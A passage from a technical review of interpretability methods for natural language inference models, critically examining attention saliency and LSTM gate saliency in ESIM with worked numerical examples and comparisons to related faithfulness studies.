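\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\, g_i\cdot(\hat v_j - \tilde u_i) \;+\; \beta_{ij}\, g'_j\cdot(\hat u_i - \tilde v_j)
$$

Attention saliency is the absolute value of this sum. Each term is an attention weight multiplied by a second factor. The second factor is the information the gradient adds to an attention map, and it measures how the score changes when a summary moves towards one word and away from the current mixture.

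A small example with invented numbers covers one direction. Suppose that "playing" in the premise has attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on "nap", "taking" and "garden", and that the derivatives of $S$ with respect to those three weights are 1, −1 and 0. These derivatives are the values of $g_i\cdot\hat v_j$. Their weighted average, which equals $g_i\cdot\tilde u_i$, is $0.7 - 0.2 + 0 = 0.5$. The derivatives with respect to the alignment scores are therefore

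$$
0.7\,(1-0.5)=0.35,\qquad 0.2\,(-1-0.5)=-0.30,\qquad 0.1\,(0-0.5)=-0.05
$$

For comparison, the last column of the table shows how far $S$ would fall if the model dropped an alignment and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, assuming that $S$ depends linearly on the summary.

| Aligned with "playing" | Attention weight | Derivative for the weight | Derivative for the alignment score | Attention saliency | Fall in $S$ if removed |
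|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nap | 0.7 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| taking | 0.2 | −1 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.38 |
| garden | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

An attention map would show "nap" as three and a half times as strong as "taking". The saliency map shows them as almost equal, because the score is more sensitive to a shift of attention towards "taking" than you would expect from that word's small weight. "Garden" has some saliency even though the derivative of the score with respect to its own weight is zero, because any weight it gains comes mostly from "nap".

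In this example, the result also depends on where one takes the derivative. Differentiating with respect to the attention weights, after the softmax, would give 1, −1 and 0, and would treat the weights as independent of each other. Ghaeini and colleagues differentiate with respect to the scores before the softmax, so their measure accounts for how raising one word's score lowers the other words' weights. Later researchers often multiply each weight by the derivative with respect to that weight instead, which here would give 0.7, −0.2 and 0.

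### What follows from the formula

If both attention weights for a pair of words are close to zero, the saliency is usually close to zero too. Attention saliency therefore mostly re-ranks the alignments that an attention map already shows, so it is poorly suited to finding an alignment that the model should have made but did not.

A weight close to 1 also gives almost no saliency, because the summary is already nearly identical to the vector of the aligned word and can barely move closer to it. If the weights in the example were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the derivatives with respect to them stayed the same, the saliency of "nap" would drop from 0.35 to about 0.03. Removing the alignment would nevertheless lower $S$ by 1.47, more than before, so the model would depend more on this alignment despite its lower saliency.

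Under the same linear assumption, the derivative in one direction of attention exactly equals the effect of removing the alignment multiplied by $1-\alpha_{ij}$. Saliency therefore understates an alignment more when the model relies on it more exclusively, and favours words whose attention is spread over several partners. Here the softmax causes the same saturation problem that affects word saliency.

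Ghaeini and colleagues do not report how often this occurs in ESIM. Chen and colleagues' alignment score is a plain dot product of long vectors, with nothing to keep it small, so weights near 1 are possible. In a nine-word hypothesis, a score 6 points above each of the others gives a weight of 0.98. Such an alignment can still have saliency through the second direction of attention, because $\beta_{ij}$ may be moderate when $\alpha_{ij}$ is close to 1. The gradients through the two directions can also cancel, leaving a pair of words with no saliency even though both summaries depend on it.

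Taking the absolute value loses more information in an attention map than in a map of words. Adding the same constant to every alignment score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the derivatives over the whole grid must sum to zero. In the example, 0.35 is balanced by −0.30 and −0.05. Exactly half of the total saliency in any ESIM map therefore belongs to alignments that, if strengthened, would lower the score of the predicted label. Without the sign, a reader can't tell whether strengthening the alignment in a dark cell would raise or lower that score.

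Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured the effect of losing the sign. They removed the token with the largest explanation weight from each input and counted a violation if the model's confidence moved in the opposite direction to the one the weight's sign indicated. Across LSTM and convolutional models with attention, raw attention weights failed this test in 31% of cases, and random weights in 43%. Multiplying each attention weight by its signed derivative cut the failure rate to 7%.

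They then repeated the test with the absolute value of the derivative. The violation rate rose from 2% to 15% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and from 6% to 25% on questions about images. Attention weights alone did worse, at 31% and 40%. The size of the gradient was therefore useful without its sign, but far less useful than the two together. The test scored single tokens and used derivatives with respect to the weights, so these percentages do not apply directly to Ghaeini and colleagues' grids. Those grids could still show the sign if positive and negative derivatives were plotted in two colours, which would take no extra computation.

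In ESIM, the vector of a premise word affects the label by three routes: it enters the comparison step directly, it forms part of the summaries for the hypothesis words, and it helps determine the alignment scores. Word saliency combines all three routes, while attention saliency isolates the third. Attention saliency therefore measures the effect of aligning "playing" and "nap" more strongly while holding the content of both words fixed. If the model predicted contradiction from the vector for "nap" alone, most of the effect would run through the direct route and would not appear in the attention saliency map.

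### The garden sentences

Ghaeini and colleagues trained ESIM-50 and ESIM-300 on SNLI and first observed that alignments are often the same whatever label the model predicts. In their garden example, ESIM-50 correctly labels the three hypotheses as contradiction, neutral and entailment, but its three attention maps look much alike.

The saliency maps differ clearly. For the nap hypothesis, the most salient alignments are between "is playing" and "taking a nap" and within the phrase about the garden. For the hypothesis that adds a family, the strongest alignment is between "kid" and "her family". For the entailed hypothesis, it is between "is having fun" and "kid is playing". Ghaeini and colleagues conclude that attention saliency pinpoints the alignments that "contribute most critically to the final prediction", while attention alone reveals little.

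Two of the three maps match what a person would point to, since playing conflicts with napping and, at least by the loose standards of photo captions, implies having fun. The neutral map is also reasonable, because the premise doesn't mention a family and "kid" is its most closely related word.

The salience of the garden phrase is harder to explain. Both sentences place the kid in the garden, so that alignment is no reason to call them contradictory. Perhaps the model uses it to establish that the two sentences describe the same scene, as the SNLI convention assumes. Or perhaps the derivative is negative, and a stronger match between the two phrases would make contradiction less likely. The two explanations imply opposite signs, so the signed derivative would have distinguished them.

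The contrast between the rows of attention maps and saliency maps is also partly a result of how the comparison was set up. ESIM computes its alignments before it has a label, from sentences that share most of their words, so the attention maps should look similar. The saliency maps show derivatives of three different quantities, which are the scores for contradiction in the first, neutral in the second and entailment in the third. Taking the derivative of each class score would normally produce three different maps even for a single pair of sentences. Plotting all three for each hypothesis would have been a useful control. If "playing" and "nap" stood out equally for every label, the map would show that the alignment matters to the model in general, but not that it favours contradiction.

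Ghaeini and colleagues also don't state how they normalised the values in their maps to a scale from 0 to 1. If they scaled each map separately, every map contains a cell at full strength, even when all its derivatives are tiny. The attention maps may show rescaled alignment scores instead of attention weights, since the text describes them as similarities between hidden states. The sentences on the axes, where the premise is "A little kid is playing in a garden", also differ slightly from those in the text.

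### John, Mary and the man who ordered a book

Their second comparison keeps the sentences fixed and changes the model. The premises are "John ordered a book from amazon" and "Mary ordered a book from amazon", and the hypothesis for both is "A man ordered a book". ESIM-300 correctly predicts entailment for John and contradiction for Mary. ESIM-50 predicts neutral for both, apparently because it does not connect the names with gender.

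The attention maps of the two models again look similar. ESIM-300 does not seem to align "John" or "Mary" with "man" much more or less strongly than ESIM-50 does. In the saliency maps, ESIM-50 has its highest values on the alignment of "ordered", while ESIM-300 has more saliency on the alignment of the names with "man". Ghaeini and colleagues infer that the models compute similar alignments but use them differently.

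This is the best evidence in the study, because the two models disagree about the same sentences, the attention maps don't show why, and the saliency maps differ at the words that decide the answer. The formula also supports the inference. If two models have the same attention weights, any difference in saliency must come from the second factor, which depends on the word vectors and the stages after attention. ESIM-300's vectors for the names could encode gender, and its later layers could respond to it, without the model aligning the words any more strongly.

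The labels again complicate the comparison, because the ESIM-50 maps show derivatives of the neutral score and the ESIM-300 maps show derivatives of the entailment or contradiction score. Some of the difference could come from the choice of score rather than the models. Plotting the derivative of the entailment score for both models would remove this doubt.

It is also unclear whether the example needs a grid of word pairs. Word saliency might have given high values to "John", "Mary" and "man" in ESIM-300 and to "ordered" in ESIM-50. Only one word in the hypothesis could agree or conflict with a person's name, so a reader could have paired them without the grid. Attention saliency has a clearer advantage in longer sentences, where a salient word could plausibly be paired with several others.

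### Counting and chronology

The appendix contains five more pairs, all of which ESIM-50 labels correctly. Three involve counting. In the first, the premise describes six men, two with shirts and four without, taking a break from work on a building, and the hypothesis changes six to seven. In the second, the premise gives only the two groups, two men and four men, and the hypothesis gives the total of six. In the third, the hypothesis keeps the total but swaps the groups, so that four men have shirts and two do not.

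The remaining two pairs involve time and share the hypothesis "A man ordered a book yesterday". The label is neutral if the man "just ordered" the book and entailment if he ordered it 30 hours ago. The second label is not strictly correct, because before six in the morning, 30 hours ago was the day before yesterday.

Ghaeini and colleagues print the attention and saliency maps for these pairs but leave interpreting them to future work. The pairs could have tested the method harder than the garden sentences do. The pair with the swapped groups is the best example, because its two sentences contain exactly the same words and only context can reveal the contradiction. If the model got the answer by comparing the groups, saliency should be high in the cell pairing "two" with "four". If saliency fell on "building" or "break" instead, the correct answer would look more like luck.

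The second and third counting pairs would also make a natural test of arithmetic. A model could label the second pair as entailment because the sentences overlap so heavily, without adding two and four. It would then have to treat the third pair, where the groups are swapped, differently even though those sentences overlap more. The saliency maps might have helped show how ESIM-50 handled both pairs, although changing the numbers and checking the labels would have been more direct.

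Another figure compares ESIM-50 trained on SNLI with ESIM-50 trained on MultiNLI, using the entailed garden hypothesis. Both versions predict the correct label. The text does not interpret this comparison either.

### Were the insights unavailable before?

Ghaeini and colleagues write in their introduction that their methods reveal insights that inspecting attention and word saliency does not provide. In their conclusion, they make the broader claim that these insights are "not achievable by previous explanation techniques", which would also cover techniques such as erasure, LIME and integrated gradients.

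Ghaeini and colleagues support attention saliency with ten sentence pairs and discuss five of them in the text. The only earlier technique they compare it with is the attention map. They show no word-saliency map, although they name word saliency in the claim, and no erasure map, although they cite earlier work on erasure. They have no random baseline to show how often an arbitrary grid would seem to make sense, and no corpus-wide statistic, though SNLI has about 3,000 test pairs for each label. Apart from ESIM-50's two mistakes over John and Mary, every map comes from a correct prediction, where readers already have a good reason for the label in mind and can look for it in the map.

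Part of the claim holds without any experiment, namely that attention saliency contains information missing from both word saliency and attention weights. For the garden premise and the nap hypothesis, word saliency gives 16 numbers and attention saliency gives 63. Nobody can recover the 63 from the 16, because the derivative for a word merges the effects of all its alignments with those of the other two routes. Attention weights cannot supply the missing information either, since they do not depend on the later stages of the model.

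The stronger form of the claim fails on similar grounds. Earlier researchers had not produced such insights into alignments, but their techniques could have. Anyone in 2018 could have deleted a single alignment, by setting its score so low that its softmax weight was effectively zero, and recorded the change in the class score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had already described erasure for internal units. Erasing each alignment in ESIM would have produced a grid of the same size, with signed values and without the saturation problem. It would have taken 63 runs of the model for the nap pair, compared with one backward pass for the gradient, but that was still feasible.

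There are good defences of the study by Ghaeini and colleagues, though they do not support a claim about every previous technique. The study is six pages long, including references, and they call it a case study in the subtitle. Their purpose was to propose a display and illustrate it, and they describe the methods only as potentially useful for other tasks. They could also argue that a word-saliency map was unnecessary because it cannot show pairs of words. Their standard of evidence was normal for the time. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) note in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* that researchers have mostly assessed attention maps by looking at a few sentences.

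Larger studies support the more modest idea that gradients add information to attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights in bidirectional LSTM models agreed only weakly and inconsistently with gradient-based measures of importance, on inference and other tasks. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reports that, in experiments by Serrano and Smith, rankings that combined a weight with its gradient identified the words a decision depends on better than the weights alone. Both findings concern single words, so they leave open whether the pairs in an attention-saliency grid are the right ones.

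### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use randomly drawn sentence pairs that cover all three labels and include both right and wrong predictions. For each pair, it would differentiate the same class score in every model, keep the sign, and state whether that score is raw or a probability. It would compare attention saliency with attention weights, the effect of erasing alignments, and a grid built from word saliency, for instance by multiplying the saliencies of the two words in each cell. If the word-saliency grid did as well as attention saliency, differentiating with respect to the alignments would have added little.

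Two further baselines, random scores and a ranking of words purely by position, would guard against patterns unrelated to meaning. The positional baseline is useful because *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that saliency in LSTMs concentrates on the last steps of a sequence. ESIM processes each sentence in both directions, which should soften the effect. Still, "her family" comes at the end of the neutral garden hypothesis, so a map that highlights it would be more convincing if the same words also stood out near the beginning of a sentence. Comparing the maps with those from a model with randomised weights would also help.

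The comparison would also need a definition of success, since agreement with humans and faithfulness require different tests. Researchers can measure agreement with humans using e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that explain each label. Nguyen and colleagues used it to assess attention between two LSTM encoders on entailed pairs. They also built an alternative map without an inference model, scoring each word by how similar its embedding was to those of the content words in the other sentence.

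This heuristic matched the human highlights fairly well, while the model's attention was only loosely related to those highlights. When Nguyen and colleagues used the heuristic as the reference, with 0.5 as chance, the human highlights scored between 0.63 and 0.65 for most cut-offs and attention scored between 0.52 and 0.57. A map can evidently look sensible to people yet contain no information about any model's decision. To count as evidence about ESIM, an attention-saliency map that links "playing" with "having fun" would have to do better than a list of similar words.

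*Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest thing to a test of the method's faithfulness. It evaluated several ways of ranking alignments in ESIM on SNLI, including one based on a gradient, without referring to the 2018 study. For each ranking, the researchers kept only the top-ranked share of the attention weights, set the rest to zero, and measured how far the model's three raw class scores moved. They then added up these distances over a range of shares. A lower total means that the ranking put the alignments the model needs near the top.

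| Ranking of ESIM's alignments on SNLI | Total change in class scores (lower is better) | Readability, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.24 | 3.75 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 2.13 |
| Leaving out one at a time | 1.01 | 2.67 |
| Gradient | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.99 | 1.69 |

The gradient did worse than the plain attention weights it was supposed to improve on. To keep the class scores close to their original values, Jiang and colleagues had to retain 73% of the alignments when they followed the gradient's ranking, compared with 9% for attention weights. Two annotators also rated how easily they could follow the model's decision from the explanations of 300 random test pairs, and they rated the gradient lowest. The two results may have the same cause, since explanations that retain most of the alignments are bound to be hard to read.

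The test favours attention weights. Keeping the largest weights and deleting the smallest barely changes each summary, so ranking by weight tends to preserve the output whether or not it explains anything. Ranking by gradient can delete large weights. Suppose one premise word has the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the earlier example, and another has 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Saliency ranks the alignment with weight 0.98 below even the one with weight 0.2, so keeping only the top two alignments would delete the second word's only strong alignment and reduce its summary to almost nothing.

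Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether they took the gradient before or after the softmax, so their result is not a clean replication. If they took it afterwards, the ranking would have a different problem, because alignments with almost no weight could have large derivatives. The result is still evidence against the claim that gradients identify the alignments contributing most to a prediction, since those alignments should be among the ones needed to reproduce the model's output. It is weaker evidence against the narrower reading of saliency as a measure of sensitivity to small changes. Applying integrated gradients to attention, as researchers later did with transformers, is meant to reduce saturation, but the table suggests that it did not help on ESIM.

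### From reading saliency to training it

The authors' own next step was to use saliency during training. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, added a penalty that applies when the words an annotator has marked as evidence for a label have a negative derivative. If $Z_i$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, and $X_{i,k}$ is entry $k$ of the word's embedding, the cost of a training example becomes

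$$
C = L + \lambda \sum_i \max\Big(0,\; -Z_i \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{i,k}}\Big)
$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $f$ is the model's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They added similar penalties for two internal layers, which extends the idea of the 2018 study that saliency need not stop at the input. Unlike the earlier definition, this one depends on the sign. Words that support a label should raise its score, and an absolute value could not express that.

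The experiments used small convolutional networks on two simplified tasks: detecting whether a sentence mentions an event, and deciding whether it contains the word missing from a query. The marked words were event triggers in the first task and the missing words in the second. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points on all four datasets. On ACE, a standard event extraction dataset, it rose from 74.4% to 76.9%. The experiments did not involve natural language inference or attention saliency.

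On ERE, the second event dataset, the ordinary model was 83% accurate before the new training, but only 52% of the marked words had a positive derivative. Either the model often relied on other words, or the sign of the derivative was a poor guide to what it relied on. The way Ghaeini and colleagues summed the derivatives may partly explain this result. Summing the derivatives for an embedding measures the effect of raising every dimension by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to having more or less of a word. Alignment scores don't have this problem, because each is a single number and an increase always means a stronger alignment.

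With the penalty, the share of marked words with positive derivatives on ERE rose to almost 100%. Ghaeini and colleagues then deleted the marked words to test whether the models now depended on them more. The rate at which the model detected real events fell by 19.1% after saliency training, compared with 15.4% after ordinary training. On ACE the figures were 40.9% and 32.6%, and the differences on the two question-answering datasets were 1.4 and 3.0 points. Saliency training thus increased dependence on the marked words on all four datasets, as intended, but the increases were modest compared with the change in the derivatives.

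## What do an LSTM's gates show about how it reads a sentence pair?

Attention saliency covers only the step at which ESIM aligns the two sentences. ESIM runs LSTMs before and after that step, and their gates control what enters the memory and how long it stays there. Ghaeini and colleagues therefore also plotted the gates and their derivatives. Other researchers had already examined raw gate values, including those of a natural language inference model.

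### Raw gate values

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel source code. They measured how often each gate entry was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Some forget-gate entries stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so the matching memory entries kept their contents for very long stretches. No forget-gate entry was almost always shut. In the upper layers many gates were nearly open or nearly shut, but first-layer gates mostly had middling values, which Karpathy and colleagues could not explain. A few memory entries had an obvious meaning, such as one that switched on inside quotation marks and could stay on for about 230 characters.

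Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, object that most entries had no such meaning and that it is unclear how the entries combine to produce a prediction. The second objection also applies to inference models. An open gate lets information through, but a reader cannot tell from its value which label that information favoured.

### Remembering mismatches

Wang and Jiang studied gates in a model whose design makes them easier to interpret. Their match-LSTM processes the hypothesis one word at a time. At each word, it receives the word's hidden state joined to an attention-weighted summary of the premise for that word, so its gates respond to the comparison between the sentences as well as to the word. The classifier receives only the last hidden state. If "cat" at the start of the hypothesis fails to match "dog" in the premise, the memory must therefore carry some trace of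 the mismatch to the end for the classifier to detect it.

The input gates averaged 0.287 (standard deviation 0.084) for stop words such as articles and prepositions, 0.347 (0.116) for content words, and 0.444 (0.104) for "not", which can change the label on its own. Wang and Jiang concluded that the gates help the model separate important matches from unimportant ones.

The difference in input gate values between stop words and content words is small compared with how much the values vary within each group. If the values follow bell curves, a random content word has a higher value than a random stop word about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On the same assumption, "not" has a higher value than another random stop word about 88% of the time, so the result for negation is much clearer.

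The forget gates differed by label. The last column of the table shows each mean raised to the fifth power, which is the share of a memory entry that would remain after five words if the gate stayed at its mean value.

| Label | Mean forget gate | Standard deviation | Share left after five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.446 | 0.123 | 0.018 |
| Neutral | 0.507 | 0.148 | 0.033 |
| Contradiction | 0.536 | 0.170 | 0.044 |

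A difference of 0.09 in the mean thus becomes a ratio of about 2.5 after five words. The shares are only illustrative, because a product of averages can be far from the average of the products. Suppose half the entries of a forget gate stay at 0.99 and the other half at 0.02. After five words, the first half keeps 95% of its contents and the second half almost nothing, so the average is about 48%. Raising the mean gate value, 0.505, to the fifth power gives only about 3%. If the match-LSTM's gates were as close to fully open or shut as those in the upper layers of Karpathy and colleagues' models, its memory could last much longer than the table implies.

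In Wang and Jiang's example of a contradiction, the forget gates were high from the word after "A cat washes" until the end of the hypothesis. In the entailed example, they were lower throughout. Wang and Jiang hypothesised from the examples and the averages that the LSTM retains important mismatches and discards good matches. If no mismatch remains at the end, the classifier predicts entailment by default. Otherwise it predicts neutral or contradiction, depending on the kind of mismatch.

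The hypothesis is plausible, but the averages support only part of it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a forget-gate value from a contradiction is higher than one from an entailed pair about 67% of the time, but higher than one from a neutral pair only about 55% of the time. Average forget-gate values therefore hardly distinguish contradictions from neutral pairs. Wang and Jiang also don't specify whether the standard deviations describe variation across words, sentence pairs or dimensions.

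Their table of errors allows a rough check. If the model misses a contradiction because it has forgotten the mismatch, it should label the pair as entailment. The model mislabelled 414 contradictions, 159 as entailment and 255 as neutral, so in most of these errors it seems to have kept some sign of a mismatch but misclassified it. Forgetting fits the errors on neutral pairs slightly better, since the model labelled 340 of those 590 pairs as entailment.

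The averages might also reflect the hypotheses alone, since their wording differs between labels and different words produce different gate values regardless of the premise. Pairing the same hypotheses with unrelated premises would show how much of the difference between labels depends on comparing the two sentences. A more direct test would hold the forget gates at their average value for entailment and count how many contradictions the model then labels as entailed. Wang and Jiang ran neither test. They drew no firm conclusion about the output gates, which seemed to rise and fall with the input gates but at higher values.

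### What the derivative of a gate measures

Gate saliency addresses the objection that raw gate values have no connection to the label. Ghaeini and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to each entry of each gate. They didn't expand these derivatives, but expanding them explains one of their main observations.

Let $z_k$ be the new content that word $k$ offers to the memory, the $\tanh$ term in the LSTM equations. The memory is then $c_k = f_k \odot c_{k-1} + i_k \odot z_k$ and the hidden state is $h_k = o_k \odot \tanh(c_k)$. Let $D_k$ be the derivative of the class score $S$ with respect to the memory $c_k$, and $H_k$ its derivative with respect to $h_k$, both including all the effects on later words and later stages. The three gate derivatives are

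$$
\frac{\partial S}{\partial i_k} = D_k \odot z_k, \qquad
\frac{\partial S}{\partial f_k} = D_k \odot c_{k-1}, \qquad
\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_k} = H_k \odot \tanh(c_k)
$$

The first two share the factor $D_k$. The third contains $H_k$, which also contributes to $D_k$, because the memory affects the score partly through the hidden state:

$$
D_k = H_k \odot o_k \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_k)\big) + D_{k+1}\odot f_{k+1}
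$$

An example with invented numbers for a single dimension shows how much the shared factor $D_k$ matters. At "nap", let $D_k$ be 0.8, the new content 0.5 and the previous memory −0.4. The input gate's derivative is 0.40 and the forget gate's is −0.32. At "garden", let $D_k$ be 0.1, the new content 0.6 and the previous memory 0.5. The derivatives are 0.06 and 0.05. Both gates have much higher saliency at "nap", although the new content and the previous memory are slightly larger in magnitude at "garden".

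Ghaeini and colleagues found that saliency was fairly consistent across the three gates of the same LSTM, and therefore interpreted the gates jointly. The formulas make some agreement likely in any LSTM. All three saliency curves largely track how sensitive the score is to the LSTM's state at a word, so their similarity doesn't provide three independent pieces of evidence that the word matters. Ghaeini and colleagues also left out the memory cell because it behaved much like the output gate, and the shared factor $H_k$ would help produce that similarity too.

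The LSTM's memory starts at zero, so the forget gate has no saliency at the first word the LSTM processes. Later in the sentence, its saliency grows with the contents of the memory, which can build up well beyond 1 in dimensions where the forget gate stays near 1, whereas new content always lies between −1 and 1. A forget-gate curve may therefore rise towards the end of a sentence even if the last words have no special importance.

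Gate saliency has one advantage over word saliency. Differentiating with respect to the gate's value leaves out the sigmoid's slope, so an almost fully open gate can still have high saliency.

But a high derivative doesn't mean that the gate let much through. If an input gate has the value 0.05 and a derivative of 0.40, shutting it completely would lower the score by only about 0.02. The high saliency means that opening the gate further would have made a difference. Multiplying each derivative by its gate gives a better estimate of what the gate contributed:

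$$
i_k \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial i_k} + f_k \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial f_k}
= D_k \odot (i_k \odot z_k + f_k \odot c_{k-1}) = D_k \odot c_k
$$

The two products divide the memory's estimated contribution between the current word and what the LSTM has kept from earlier words, so they would have tested the idea of remembered mismatches more directly than the saliency curves do.

### The garden hypotheses

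Ghaeini and colleagues plotted the gates of ESIM-50 for the three garden hypotheses. In the neutral one, saliency was heavily concentrated on "with her family" at the end, where the gates also had high values. Since the hypothesis would follow from the premise without these words, they concluded that the focus on them explains the model's decision.

Their examples support that conclusion better than the curves do. The entailed hypothesis is the neutral one without "with her family", and ESIM-50 labels it as entailment. Removing the phrase therefore changes the model's label, which confirms, without any derivatives, that the phrase matters. The gate curves are consistent with this test in the one case where a reader can compare them, which is encouraging. But the phrase is also at the end of the sentence, where forget-gate saliency in a forward LSTM may be high for other reasons.

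In the contradiction example, saliency in the encoding LSTM was high at both "taking" and "in", while in the inference LSTM it was concentrated on "nap", the word that conflicts with "playing". Ghaeini and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in the neutral example. They attributed the narrowing to the attention between the two layers, which compares words with the other sentence before the inference LSTM receives them.

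This is the most interesting finding about the gates, because a single score per word would not show such a change between layers. However, ESIM's pooling may explain some of the change. Max pooling keeps only the highest value in each dimension, so the derivative that passes through it enters the inference LSTM at only one word per dimension. Attention then spreads the derivative over many words before it reaches the encoding LSTM. The inference LSTM could therefore have sharper saliency even if the model had learned nothing about conflicts between sentences. Plotting the same curves for an ESIM with random weights, or for one trained with only average pooling, would separate the two explanations.

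The backward LSTMs showed similar general trends but sometimes focused on different parts of the sentence, which Ghaeini and colleagues describe as a complementary understanding. Some difference is unavoidable because the forward and backward LSTMs have different memories when they reach the same word. At "nap", the forward LSTM has processed "A kid is taking a", and the backward LSTM has processed the words about the garden. The backward forget gate must also have zero saliency at the last word of the sentence, because the backward LSTM starts there.

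### What the norm leaves out

All these curves show norms, so each point gives the overall size of 50 derivatives and discards their signs. Suppose a gate has only two entries. Derivatives of 1 and 1 have the same norm as derivatives of 1 and −1, about 1.41. Opening both entries wider by the same small amount would raise the score in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. A peak at "with her family" therefore doesn't show whether letting in more of the phrase would make the neutral label more or less likely.

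The norm also hides which dimensions were involved. Two words with equally high peaks could affect separate parts of the memory, or the second could overwrite what the first stored. Wang and Jiang's plots avoided this problem by giving each of their 150 dimensions its own row, although the meaning of individual rows was unknown.

The norm of a gate's value has a further problem for the forget gate. A high value means that the LSTM keeps its old memory, as one would expect at an unimportant word, while a low value could mark an important word that replaces what came before. Finding the words that the LSTM takes in therefore requires reading the input and forget gate curves in opposite ways.

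### Were gates "rarely analyzed"?

Ghaeini and colleagues write that LSTM gates are "rarely analyzed", possibly because they are complex and have so many dimensions. Such work was indeed rare, but Wang and Jiang had already analysed gates on the same task and corpus. They gave averages over the test set, whereas Ghaeini and colleagues gave curves for three hypotheses and did not cite the earlier study. ESIM's designers had also plotted the norms of its input gates. Outside inference, *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applied the saturation statistics of Karpathy and colleagues to gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Ghaeini and colleagues added the use of the derivative in 2018.

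ESIM's designers had gone further and made gate norms part of an inference model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, turned each sentence into a single vector without any attention between the sentences. Part of that vector was a weighted average of the hidden states, with each word weighted by the norm of its input gate:

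$$
v = \frac{\lVert i_1\rVert\, h_1 + \dots + \lVert i_n\rVert\, h_n}{\lVert i_1\rVert + \dots + \lVert i_n\rVert}
$$

They also tried the other gates, using $1-f_k$ for the forget gate so that a word counts for more when the LSTM discards more of its old memory. The table gives MultiNLI accuracy in per cent.

| Source of the weights | Genres seen in training | Other genres |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 73.5 | 73.6 |
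| Forget gate, as $1-f_k$ | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Output gate | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| No gate weights | 72.8 | 73.6 |

The input-gate weights added 0.7 points on familiar genres and nothing on new ones. The model also used average and maximum pooling, so the small gain shows only that gate norms added little beyond those methods. Each version was trained separately, so the rest of the network could have compensated for the missing weights. Still, one would expect a larger gain if gate norms reliably picked out the words that matter for inference.

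### Should a gate receive any credit?

Methods that divide a prediction's score among words need a rule for gates, because a gate multiplies another signal and there is no obvious way to split credit for the product between the two. Gradient times input, for example, assigns the product's full value to each factor, so it counts that value twice.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTMs with a simple rule. When a gate $z_g$ multiplies a source signal $z_s$, and the product has relevance $R_j$, the division is

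$$
R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j
$$

They reason that the gate has already had its effect by determining how much of the source passed through. A nearly shut gate leaves a small product, which receives little relevance from the layers above. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates the same way, citing earlier evidence that relevance propagation works poorly in LSTMs when gates receive relevance.

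Arras and colleagues tested the rule on a bidirectional LSTM that classified film reviews. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences and tracked accuracy. In correctly classified sentences, deleting the words with the highest relevance first lowered accuracy faster than choosing words by squared gradient. In misclassified sentences, deleting the words with the lowest relevance first corrected more errors than using squared gradients, which did worse than deleting words at random. This second comparison is somewhat unfair to gradients, because a squared value cannot show that a word counts against a label. The experiment did not include gradient times input, which keeps the sign.

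The rule understates a word's influence when the word acts mainly through the gates of other words. Suppose that in "The kid is not playing", "not" affects the label only by partly shutting the input gate at "playing". The rule then assigns all the relevance to "playing" and none to "not", even though "not" changed the result. In practice, "not" also adds its own content to the memory, and Arras and colleagues found relevance on negations, with a sign that depended on the words that followed.

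Gate saliency measures how the model's score would change if a gate changed, while relevance propagation divides the existing score among the words. The two are therefore compatible, even though gate saliency plots a score for every gate and the relevance propagation rule sets all such scores to zero. A gate can have high saliency even if it should receive no separate share of the model's score.

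*Contextual decomposition*, the method that Murdoch and colleagues proposed, uses the gates to find interactions between words. It splits each hidden state into two parts, $h_k = \beta_k + \gamma_k$, where $\beta_k$ comes only from a chosen phrase and $\gamma_k$ involves at least some other words. The difficulty is that sigmoids and $\tanh$ functions mix their inputs. Murdoch and colleagues separate the inputs by averaging over the orders in which they could arrive, much as Shapley values do. For two inputs, the share of the first is

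$$
L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)
$$

After this step, the input gate and the new content are both sums, and multiplying them out gives one term for each combination. Take the phrase "bad" in "not bad", with invented numbers for one dimension and no bias terms. Let "bad" contribute 0.3 to the input gate and −0.5 to the new content, and let "not" contribute 0.4 and 0.9. The product is $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, which breaks down as follows:

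- "bad" alone: $0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.15$
- "not" alone: $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$
- the two together: $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.07$

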